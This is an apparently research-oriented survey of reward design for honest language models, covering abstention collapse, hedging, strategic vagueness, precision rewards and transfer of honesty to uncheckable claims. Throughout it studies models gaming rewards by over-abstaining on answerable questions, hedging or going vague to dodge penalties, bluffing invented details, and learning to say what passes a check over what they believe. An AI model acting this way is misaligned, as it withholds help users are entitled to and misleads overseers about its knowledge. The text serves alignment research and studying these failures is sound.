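When none of the model's attempts at a question is correct, training rightly reinforces "I don't know" strongly. But if most of the training questions are like this, the model learns to say it even on questions it could answer. Once all eight of its answers to a question are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from that question and no longer produces the answers that could earn the full reward.

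Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. They examined the groups of responses that two models produced on two sets of trivia questions. Among the groups that can teach a model when to abstain, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

Their fix makes the reward depend on whether any answer in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns −1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Because abstaining would still be rewarded too often early on, they begin with a stage in which half the questions give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group with no correct answer teaches the model nothing. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

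These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last column is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the average score when an error loses one point.

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
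| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Both models kept answering when trained with KARL, and they got more questions right than before training. But they also made more errors than they did with the fixed reward, and for Qwen the extra errors outweighed the extra correct answers. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on both models using a different score, which gives more credit for answering. With a penalty of 3 per error, the fixed reward would score higher than KARL on both.

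KARL's reward can also penalize justified abstention too heavily. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one correct answer 57% of the time. When it does, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, even though an attempt to answer would have had a 90% chance of being wrong.

In experiments where every first-stage question used the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped saying "I don't know" entirely. The second stage did not restore this answer, because the model never gave it and so was never rewarded for it.

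### Why the usual safeguard doesn't help

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model may not stop a model from abstaining on every question. Both the push from the reward and the pull back toward the original model are proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers a question. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So as the model gets close to never answering, the pull that should make it answer again weakens along with the push from the reward.

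The proof applies under three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be a separate action, and the model must use the same limited internal signal to decide whether to answer different questions. If it could decide about each question independently, it would learn to answer the ones it knows. When the signal is shared, losses on hard questions can make the model more reluctant to answer easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured a comparable spillover between correct and buggy programs.

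Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia. During training, they tested it on 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to less than 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

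In a control, the hard questions stayed in the training data but no longer counted toward the reward. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at almost 100%, so the reward for the hard questions had caused the collapse. By the end of training, the influence of both the reward and the safeguard had fallen to essentially zero.

A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then began answering again. At the end, its median probability of answering was back to almost 100%, but the average was only 65%, so it still left many questions unanswered. This was a single run, and few developers would wait that long for a model to recover.

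Average reward does not reveal the collapse. A model that answers everything starts with a negative average reward, which rises toward zero as the model stops answering, so the curve looks like progress. Developers should instead track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

Che and colleagues built their training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. They haven't shown that free-form refusals collapse in the same way. The loss from answering everything helps explain why TruthRL, which used the same three-way reward, avoided the collapse. Its Llama model got more questions right than wrong before training, so answering gained points on average. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both models initially got more questions wrong than right, and the one with the larger gap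 ended up abstaining more. The two papers used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a developer can easily check before training whether answering everything would lose points.

### Training confidence instead of silence

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, so it keeps getting feedback on every question. The developer chooses a confidence threshold after training.

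As in the combined reward discussed earlier, they add points for a correct answer to a Brier score, but α points instead of one. If the model is right with probability p and reports it accurately, its average reward, apart from a constant, is

αp − p(1 − p) = (α − 1)p + p².

With α = 1, the reward is p², which barely increases with p when p is close to zero. Che and colleagues recommend setting α above 1 so that greater accuracy always raises the reward noticeably, and they used α = 2.

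With the same mixture of questions, the share that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered once the threshold was applied rose from 47% to about 80%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of the questions, with 94% accuracy and a penalty of 0.05. However, the researchers used a trained probe to read confidence from the models' internal activations, and didn't test whether the models could express the same confidence in words.

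Mohamadi and colleagues, in contrast, found that whenever errors carried a penalty, a model trained to state its confidence did worse than models trained to abstain. Their abstaining models collapsed into abstention only at the harshest penalty, so training confidence separately had less to fix. Such training seems most useful when the questions are hard enough that a model trained to abstain might do so on most of them.

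### Why the threshold is often 50%

If a model gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, Chow's threshold, the confidence above which it should answer, is 50%, because the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *TIAR* that these fixed rewards treat all questions alike. They want the group of answers sampled for each question to determine how strongly training encourages abstention.

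Pan and colleagues' method computes the adjusted rewards as usual, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's, where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group, excluding abstentions. In the group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6, so each abstention's adjusted reward rises from 0.71 to 1.37. If five of the six answers are correct, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37. Adding this term to the reward itself would shift the group's average and weaken the signal for correct answers to hard questions. When Pan and colleagues tried that, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

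Their method changes the strength of the push but leaves the threshold at 50%, because 1 − 2p̂ changes sign there. It also gives abstention an even larger boost when every attempt is wrong, which could make the trap that Gao and colleagues describe worse. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, so their results provide little evidence of whether it does.

The measured benefit was small. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with groups of eight and tested it on 31 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their method beat the fixed reward on 17 datasets, using a score that combines how many unanswerable questions the model declines with how often its abstentions are justified. If the two methods were equally good, theirs would still win on at least 17 datasets more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Each result comes from a single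 training run.

Standard GRPO can cancel the effect of raising the penalty to set a higher threshold, for the same reason that it blunts large penalties for bluffs caught in random checks. Suppose seven of eight answers are "I don't know" and one is wrong. The wrong answer's adjusted reward is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. If the one remaining answer is correct, it gets +2.65. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, the model behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure, but training would encourage it to answer questions that it gets right only 60% of the time.

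Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, makes the size of the penalty matter again. But silence can still spread, since Che and colleagues' language models collapsed without that division.

### Hedging every claim

A model writing a biography with thirty claims can express doubt about every one, which is a less obvious failure than refusing to write it. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of uncertainty in long answers, found that models taught to express doubt also began to do so about facts they could state correctly.

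The researchers split each model's answers into single claims, checked them against outside sources, and rewrote some of the false ones as statements of uncertainty. "She was born on 15 August 1974" might become "I am not sure when she was born". Many of these rewrites are closer to abstaining on a claim than to hedging it, since they drop the specific detail, such as the date. The researchers fine-tuned models on the rewritten answers, then trained the models to prefer these answers to versions that expressed doubt about true claims and left false ones unchanged.

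These are the average numbers of claims in an answer from Mistral 7B:

| | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before training | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| After both stages | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact, before training | 28.4 | 4.6 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 24.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| After both stages | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

In the biographies, training removed about 21 false claims and 5 true ones. It added only about 6 statements of uncertainty, so most of the false claims disappeared without one in their place. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, most of the model's claims were true before training, and training removed almost three true claims for every false one.

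Yang and colleagues also asked the model directly about the facts it had called uncertain. They counted a doubt as justified if it concerned a specific detail and the model answered wrongly. In biographies 81% of its doubts were justified, and on LongFact 55% were. The figures after fine-tuning alone were 77% and 44%, so teaching the model when not to express doubt helped.

Human readers found answers most helpful when the training data was meant to express uncertainty in 20% of the claims. At 60%, the answers became less helpful and less fluent. The experiment shows that expressions of doubt can spread to things a model knows, but the models learned from prepared examples, without a reward or penalty for each hedge.

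Such a scoring rule could easily lead a model to hedge everything. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 and a wrong one −1, while a hedged claim earns 0.8 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's chance of being correct is p, a plain claim earns 2p − 1 on average and a hedged one earns 0.8p, so the model should hedge every claim it is less than 83% sure of. If hedged claims earned full credit when correct, hedging would earn more on average at any confidence below 100%. Che and colleagues similarly warn that judge models weaken the incentive to report confidence accurately when they give credit for hedged answers.

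If the overseer can't find out whether a claim is true, a hedged claim gets the same reward whether the model is nearly certain or guessing. Rewarding hedged claims more than plain ones would then teach the model to put "probably" in front of every claim, and readers could no longer tell which ones it doubts. A Brier score avoids this problem, but only when the overseer can find out whether the claim is true.

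## Does the penalty make answers vague?

A model can also avoid penalties by making its claims less specific. Suppose it is 90% sure that a bridge opened in 1947 and 99% sure that it opened in the 1940s. If a correct claim earns 1 and a wrong one loses L, "1947" earns 0.9 − 0.1L on average and "in the 1940s" earns 0.99 − 0.01L. The decade scores higher by 0.09(1 + L), so it wins even with no penalty, and the gap grows as the penalty rises. A reward that depends only on whether claims are true therefore favors the vaguer claim, even when the model is nearly sure of the precise one.

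### A reader who assumes the worst

Economists have worked out when a suspicious reader can prevent this. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed sellers who know the quality of their product and can't lie about it, but can be vague. One can represent each message as the set of qualities it leaves possible, which always includes the true one. A vaguer message is a larger set, and the set of all qualities is the same as saying nothing.

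Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. A seller with quality 4 can say "4", "at least 4", "between 2 and 5" or nothing. If buyers assume the worst quality that each message allows, "4" and "at least 4" both earn 4, "between 2 and 5" earns 2, and silence earns 1. No truthful message can earn more than 4, because it must allow for a quality of 4 and buyers pay for the lowest quality it allows. The same reasoning applies at every quality, so no seller can earn more than by stating the exact quality.

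Buyers are also right to treat silence as a 1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would then do better by speaking up, which would lower the average among the silent ones to 2. Sellers with quality 3 would speak up next, lowering it to 1.5, and then sellers with quality 2, leaving only those with quality 1 silent.

An overseer could treat vague answers the same way, scoring "in the 1940s" as if the model had no idea of the year. This would work less well when the model doesn't know the exact year, because it could make one up.

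### When the sender may not know

In 1985 Ronald Dye studied what happens when the sender may have no information and can't prove that it has none. Suppose 50 of 100 sellers don't know their product's quality and must stay silent. Their products are worth 3 on average. The informed sellers with quality 1 or 2, ten of each, can now hide among them. The 70 products whose sellers stay silent are worth 180 in total, so buyers pay about 2.57 for each. A seller with quality 2 does better by staying silent, and one with quality 3 does better by revealing it.

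If 90 of the 100 sellers know their quality, the only ones who stay silent are the 18 with quality 1 and the ten who don't know theirs. The price silent sellers receive falls to 48/28, or about 1.71. Fewer sellers profit from hiding their quality, but those who don't know it now receive 1.71 for products worth 3 on average.

Dye's exception usually applies to language models. A model can recall some facts precisely, others only roughly and many not at all, and when it answers "in the 1940s", the overseer usually can't tell whether it could have named the year.

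Models also differ from these sellers in that they can make things up. An ignorant seller can only stay silent and accept a low price, but a model that gets little credit for naming the decade can name a year at random. A penalty for errors discourages this if the overseer can check the year, but if it can't, demanding more detail rewards bluffing. The overseer should therefore penalize vagueness enough that the model says what it knows, but not so much that it invents details.

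### Rewards for factual precision

The most relevant training experiments reward factual precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long answers with higher factual precision. A model split each answer into claims and checked them against Google search results. The researchers cut the time for this check from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, fast enough to use during reinforcement learning.

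They first sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This side effect is expected, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

They then tried several rewards in reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer more helpful than the original model's.

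| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

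Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a bonus for the number of supported claims improved both factual measures, but the judge preferred those answers even less often. The researchers read them and found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation, but the model said only that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was vague about Wildes, but each claim in it could still be specific, so checking the claims one by one would find nothing wrong.

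The relevance reward largely fixed this. It added 0.1 whenever a judge model preferred the answer to a reference model's. Precision stayed close to its level under the precision reward, and GPT-4o now preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. The problem returned when the bonus for detail was larger.

Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision can make answers much shorter, yet in this table the number of supported claims went up. Their formula may be part of the reason, because it gives very short answers a lower score even when every claim is supported. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with only supported claims therefore scores 0.5 if it has one claim, 0.9 if it has nine, and 0.97 if it has thirty.

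The preference figures also need some caution because no people judged the answers. A judge model that doesn't look up the facts may score an invented detail higher than a true but general statement.

### All or nothing

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a much harsher reward, and their models did say less. A long-form answer earned 1 if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with three claims earns the reward 73% of the time and one with ten claims 35% of the time.

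The researchers subtracted up to 0.2 from answers that contained little information, but this wasn't enough. In the example, a three-claim answer with the full deduction would still average 0.53, compared with 0.35 for a ten-claim answer with no deduction.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, one of the two models they trained. The numbers of correct and wrong claims are calculated from the reported claim counts and accuracies.

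| Test | Claims per answer: before | After | Correct: before | After | Wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 22.6 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Biographies | 16.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

On LongFact, where most of the model's claims were already true, the model dropped about three true claims for every false one. Yang and colleagues saw a similar result on LongFact when they trained models to express doubt. On biographies, the model's answers got shorter, with ten fewer false claims and slightly more true ones. So a penalty removes the most true information on topics where the model is already accurate.

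The share of biography answers without a single error rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. But this measure counts refusals as error-free, and the trained model refused about 30% of the biography requests.

Wang and colleagues called the short answers an evasive strategy and tried two remedies. In the first, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one, ignoring accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge still preferred the short answers because the original model's contained so many errors. In the second, they rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original model had. The answers got longer but were less accurate than any other method's on all three tests.

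Both studies counted claims, and "1947" and "in the 1940s" each count as one claim. The studies show that models leave things out or change the subject, but not whether the remaining claims became vaguer.

### Captions that hedge

An experiment on image captions gives more direct evidence about vagueness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write detailed captions, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The judge could see the image, so it could check most of the claims. When the judge scored each caption from 0 to 10, the captions became much shorter. They made fewer false claims but left out more facts, even though the judge's instructions called for good coverage and a penalty for "strategic hedging".

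The researchers then had the judge compare each caption with a reference caption, list the differences and check each one against the image. Style errors counted as minor, omissions as medium and falsehoods as major. If the judge found no differences, the caption got a neutral score, so that captions that made no definite claims couldn't earn full marks.

They also varied how heavily each kind of error counted. This comes closest to testing directly what a higher penalty for falsehoods does.

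| Weight on style, omissions, falsehoods | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for falsehoods rose relative to the penalty for omissions, the captions contained fewer false claims but left out more facts. Between the top and bottom rows, the model left out about one more fact for every two falsehoods it avoided. Many developers would accept that tradeoff, but they need to measure both falsehoods and omissions to decide.

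The captions also contained hedges such as "possibly" and "a dog or a fox", at a rate of 1.75 per hundred words with the middle weights. The researchers added a penalty that allows one hedge per 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each additional one, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value. The rate fell to 0.89 per hundred words. False claims and missing facts hardly changed, which suggests that much of the hedging had not helped the reader.

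The penalty is crude, however, because it counts matches to a fixed list that includes "around", "probably" and "hard to tell", regardless of what the image shows. It penalizes a model that says a blurred sign is hard to read as much as one that avoids naming an obvious color. A model can also be vague without using any listed expression, for example by writing "a vehicle" instead of "a red van".

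### The case for honest vagueness

Vague claims are often the right ones to make. In a 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and informative.

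Their method, selective abstraction, makes uncertain claims less specific after a model has written its answer. The model splits the answer into single claims and assigns a confidence level to each. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, the last of which omits the claim entirely, and assigns confidence levels to those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, and the model then joins the results into readable text.

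To measure how much detail survives, Goren and colleagues ask how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If N people exist in a database and n of them fit the claim, its information is

I = 1 − log n / log N.

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits only one person scores 1, and "is a person", which fits everyone listed, scores 0. Dividing the total score of the claims in the edited answer by the total for the original gives the share of information the edited answer retains.

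Researchers tested five models on biographies and LongFact questions, comparing making uncertain claims vaguer with deleting them. Averaged over different levels of retained information, the error rate with vaguer claims was about 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact. Simply telling a model to be as specific as its confidence allowed worked much worse. With the same amount of information retained, error rates were 12 points higher on biographies and about 10 points higher on LongFact.

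Judge models preferred the edited answers in 58 of 100 comparisons and the originals in 21, with 21 ties. But for GPT-5.2, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 comparisons and the edited version in 3. GPT-5.2's error rate on biographies had also improved the most. When its original answer was about as accurate as the edited one, the judges tended to prefer the original for its extra detail. Vagueness seems most useful for models that make many mistakes.

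### A guarantee of accuracy

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats vagueness much as the disclosure models do. It describes a claim as a set of possible worlds, so a vaguer claim is a larger set, and saying nothing allows every world. Its method chooses the set to match the model's uncertainty, whereas a seller in the disclosure models chooses it to impress a buyer.

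They ask a model the same question 100 times and group answers that mean the same thing. Starting from the most common answer, they add the groups closest to it in meaning and write a claim that covers them all. If a model most often dates Brexit to 2020, for example, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because "2019 or 2020" is a more natural claim. They then use questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover to reach a target accuracy. With high probability, the average accuracy on similar new questions will be at least that target.

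On both question sets tested, accuracy on new questions met the targets without exceeding them by much, so the claims were not much vaguer than necessary. Jiang and colleagues report that their method lets a small model beat GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA, but the comparison isn't fair because the small model was allowed to give less specific answers.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the claims are useful. The researchers trained a model to rewrite claims for different levels of confidence. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it produced "in the year 1994" at a moderate level. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives the reader almost no information and seems very hard to refute.

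### Keeping, coarsening or dropping each claim

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes each claim in a finished answer and keeps it, replaces it with a less specific version or omits it, depending on how well the evidence supports each version. They count a claim kept in full as 1 unit of detail, a less specific one as 0.6 and an omitted one as 0.

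They applied this to GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts, which contained 11,705 claims.

| Method | Precision | Detail retained | Detail retained and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Withholding whole answers | 98.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Deleting claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Three outcomes, fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Three outcomes, tuned thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% |

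Tuning the thresholds on separate data kept 93.8% of the detail and removed most of the false claims. However, the tuned system did only slightly better than simply deleting claims, probably because it made only about 260 claims less specific and omitted 620.

The fixed thresholds were too cautious. They made about 2,100 claims less specific, roughly 1,850 more than the tuned thresholds did. Nearly all of that extra vagueness was unnecessary, because it reduced the number of unsupported claims by only about 77.

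Huang and colleagues also combine detail and accuracy in one score, in which an unsupported claim loses 1 point at either level of detail. They use it to evaluate answers and tune the thresholds, but it could also serve as a training reward. If the model gives the precise claim a probability p and the coarser one a probability q, the expected scores are

- precise: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,
- coarser: 0.6q − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1.

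Suppose a correct year earns 1 point, a correct decade earns 0.6, and a wrong answer of either kind loses 1. A model that is 90% sure of 1947 and 99% sure of the 1940s expects 0.80 for the year and 0.58 for the decade, so it should give the year. If it is 60% sure of the year and 95% sure of the decade, it expects 0.20 and 0.52, so it should give the decade. In general, the precise claim is better when its probability is more than 0.8 times that of the coarser claim. Giving more credit for detail removes the automatic advantage that vague claims have when only truth is rewarded. However, the 0.6 reflects a judgment about how much a coarser claim is worth, which someone has to make for each use.

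None of these methods rewards the model that writes the original answer for how its claims score afterwards, so it gains nothing by being vague. If developers used the score in training, the overseer would have to check both versions of a claim. It can't compute the score for claims it can't check, and a bonus for detail would again favor invented years.

### Asking for the detail

A vague answer looks the same whether the model doesn't know the exact answer or is avoiding a check. The most useful test is to ask for the missing detail. Suppose a model says "in the 1940s" in 100 cases where the researchers know the year, and they then ask for its best guess at the year. If it gets 40 right, it had good reason to be vague, but if it gets 95 right, it was withholding something it knew. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test by asking a model directly about facts it had called uncertain, and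 found that it was too cautious on the topics it knew best.

Asking for the detail can also help when nobody knows the right answer. If a model names 1947 in 19 of 20 attempts, it had a definite answer to give, whether or not that answer is true. If its answers are spread across the decade, the vagueness probably reflected real uncertainty. The researchers should ask in fresh conversations, because a model may stay consistent with what it has already said. For the same reason, cross-examination in Barnes and Christiano's work puts the questions to a copy of the debater that isn't told which point is in dispute.

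A model that withholds detail may be too cautious rather than avoiding a check. To tell which, researchers would have to change what the overseer can see, as in the proposed experiment with the simulated shop, and test whether the vagueness changes too. They should also keep the follow-up questions out of the reward, because a model that loses reward for having known the year could learn to give a different year each time it is asked. As in Dye's model, nobody could then prove that it knew.

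### Measuring detail

Developers can notice a loss of detail earlier if they report retained detail alongside precision. In Huang and colleagues' results, withholding whole answers gave 98.3% precision and kept 63% of the detail, while tuning the thresholds gave 98.7% precision and kept 94%.

Detail also has to be relevant, as the answer about Leon Wildes shows. Goren and colleagues' measure depends only on how rare a fact is, so being born in a village that produced ten people in the database would count for more than winning a Nobel Prize, which about a thousand people have done. A measure of relevance, such as Chen and colleagues' comparison with the original model's answers, would help correct for this.

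Missing information is harder for judge models to assess than false information, because a judge has to work out what should have been included rather than only check what was. In the caption study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each counted the errors in the same captions. The rank correlation between their counts was 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Gemini found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human-written caption for comparison, and 0.44 when it didn't.

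It is even harder to detect whether vagueness is intentional. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) list strategic vagueness as one of ten ways a model can covertly influence its users. They define it as ambiguous or overcautious language that seems to engage with a question while avoiding any claim that could be proved false. They induced all ten behaviors in small models, so they knew which answers contained them, and tested whether classifiers and judge models could find them. For the ten behaviors as a group, methods that looked strong under controlled conditions became unreliable under more realistic ones, and more capable judges didn't solve the problem.

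Most of the answers a judge sees are not strategically vague, so a judge that rarely errs can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are strategically vague, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. It flags 9 strategically vague answers and about 50 others, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If developers penalized every flagged answer, most of the penalties would fall on answers that were not strategically vague.

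Srivastav and colleagues list "it depends" and "many factors could be involved" as typical signs of strategic vagueness, but honest writers also use these phrases when a question has no simple answer. A judge can't determine from the text alone what else the model could have said, so asking a follow-up question would work better.

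## Does honesty trained on checkable claims carry over to the rest?

The simplest policy for unverifiable claims is to leave them out of the reward and hope that the model treats them as it has learned to treat checkable ones. How well this works depends on whether the trained behavior transfers, or carries over, to claims that nobody checked.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which the overseer can check 600, and 30% of both kinds are false. Training then cuts the error rate among the checkable claims to 5%. The other 400 claims will include 20 false ones if the improvement carries over fully, and 120 if it doesn't carry over at all. The developer sees 5% either way. Without transfer, users may end up worse off than before, because a model that is almost always right when they look something up will seem trustworthy about the rest.

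Training still affects claims that are left out of the reward. Methods like GRPO usually give a whole answer one score and apply it to every word, so an invented detail gets reinforced when the true claims around it score well.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

A model could learn either of these rules from checked claims:

- Say what I believe.
- Say what passes the check.

Suppose an overseer has a reference book that gives the opening dates of bridges but not the engineers' reasons for choosing a design. If the model believes that a bridge opened in 1947, and the book gives the same date, the model will answer "1947" whether its rule is "say what I believe" or "say what passes the check". If someone asks why the engineer chose an arch and the model has no idea, the first rule produces "I don't know", while the second lets the model write anything that sounds good.

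A model trained on checked claims could learn to be honest or to say what passes the check. These rules differ in the same way as Christiano and colleagues' direct translator and human simulator, so more checked claims of the same kind can't distinguish them, and an overseer's mistakes favor the second rule. The model could also learn something narrower than either rule, such as being honest only when a question looks like a quiz.

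Researchers can test for transfer only with claims whose truth they know. The best available test is to train a model with one check, then test it on claims that the check didn't cover and that the model takes to be uncheckable. Most studies so far use claims that the check didn't cover, but not ones that the model takes to be uncheckable.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (July 2026), Luo, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to rank its answers by confidence on one task can do so on others. They trained models either on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, or on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems. The model gives a confidence with each answer. Training pools about 1,500 answers, ranks them by confidence, and rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, by larger amounts for more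 confident answers. In a pool of four, for example, the least confident answer gains or loses 0.25 and the most confident gains or loses 2.08. The model therefore earns the most reward when it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

They measured the ranking by starting with the most confident answer, adding the others one at a time, and averaging the error rates along the way. If four answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. Lower is better. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

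| Reward | HotPotQA training: familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | BigMath training: familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The ranking reward did best in every column, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the skill transfers. Some of the gain did carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but most did not. HotPotQA training improved the score by 0.16 on familiar tasks and 0.03 on unfamiliar ones, and BigMath training improved it by 0.17 and 0.04. Rewarding correctness alone made the ranking on unfamiliar tasks worse than before training.

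The transfer was also sensitive to batch size. When the researchers cut the number of questions in each HotPotQA training batch from 48 to 32 or 16, the score on familiar tasks hardly moved. On unfamiliar tasks, where lower scores are better, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 with 32 questions and 0.48 with 16, both worse than the original model's 0.44. A developer who could measure only the familiar tasks would not have noticed that the model got worse on the others.

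The Brier reward seems to have taught the model mostly to sound less sure of everything, which is an easy way to look honest. It cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 57 points to 5 on HotPotQA, and from 40 points to 23 on unfamiliar tasks. But on HotPotQA questions that all the trained models got right or all got wrong, the Brier model's average confidence was 45% for right answers and 39% for wrong ones, compared with 89% and 52% for the model trained with the ranking reward. Lowering confidence on every answer carries over easily to new tasks, but it gives readers little help in deciding which answers to trust.

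The trained models would get 57 to 59% of medical exam questions right if they answered all of them. The researchers set a target of 75% accuracy. The ranking model beat it with 78.9%, but it answered only 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3%), getting 30 right. The Brier model got 13 out of 18 right. Both models answered too few questions for the comparison to mean much.

An exam question plainly has an answer key, so a model following the rule "say what passes the check" would have the same reason to rank its answers well. The study is evidence that a skill partly carries over to a new subject. Honesty about unverifiable claims would need that kind of transfer, but the transfer doesn't establish it. The method requires automatic checking of every training answer, and Luo and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

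### From easy questions to hard ones

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) sets a harsher test, in which a developer has labels for an easy task but none for the hard task that matters. Easy-to-hard methods train on the easy task and rely on generalization. Unsupervised methods use no labels and look for a way of sorting statements into true and false that is consistent by the model's own standards. One of them adds "Yes" to one copy of a question and "No" to another, then searches the model's activations for a direction along which the two copies get confident, opposite scores, a condition that truth meets but many other properties meet too.

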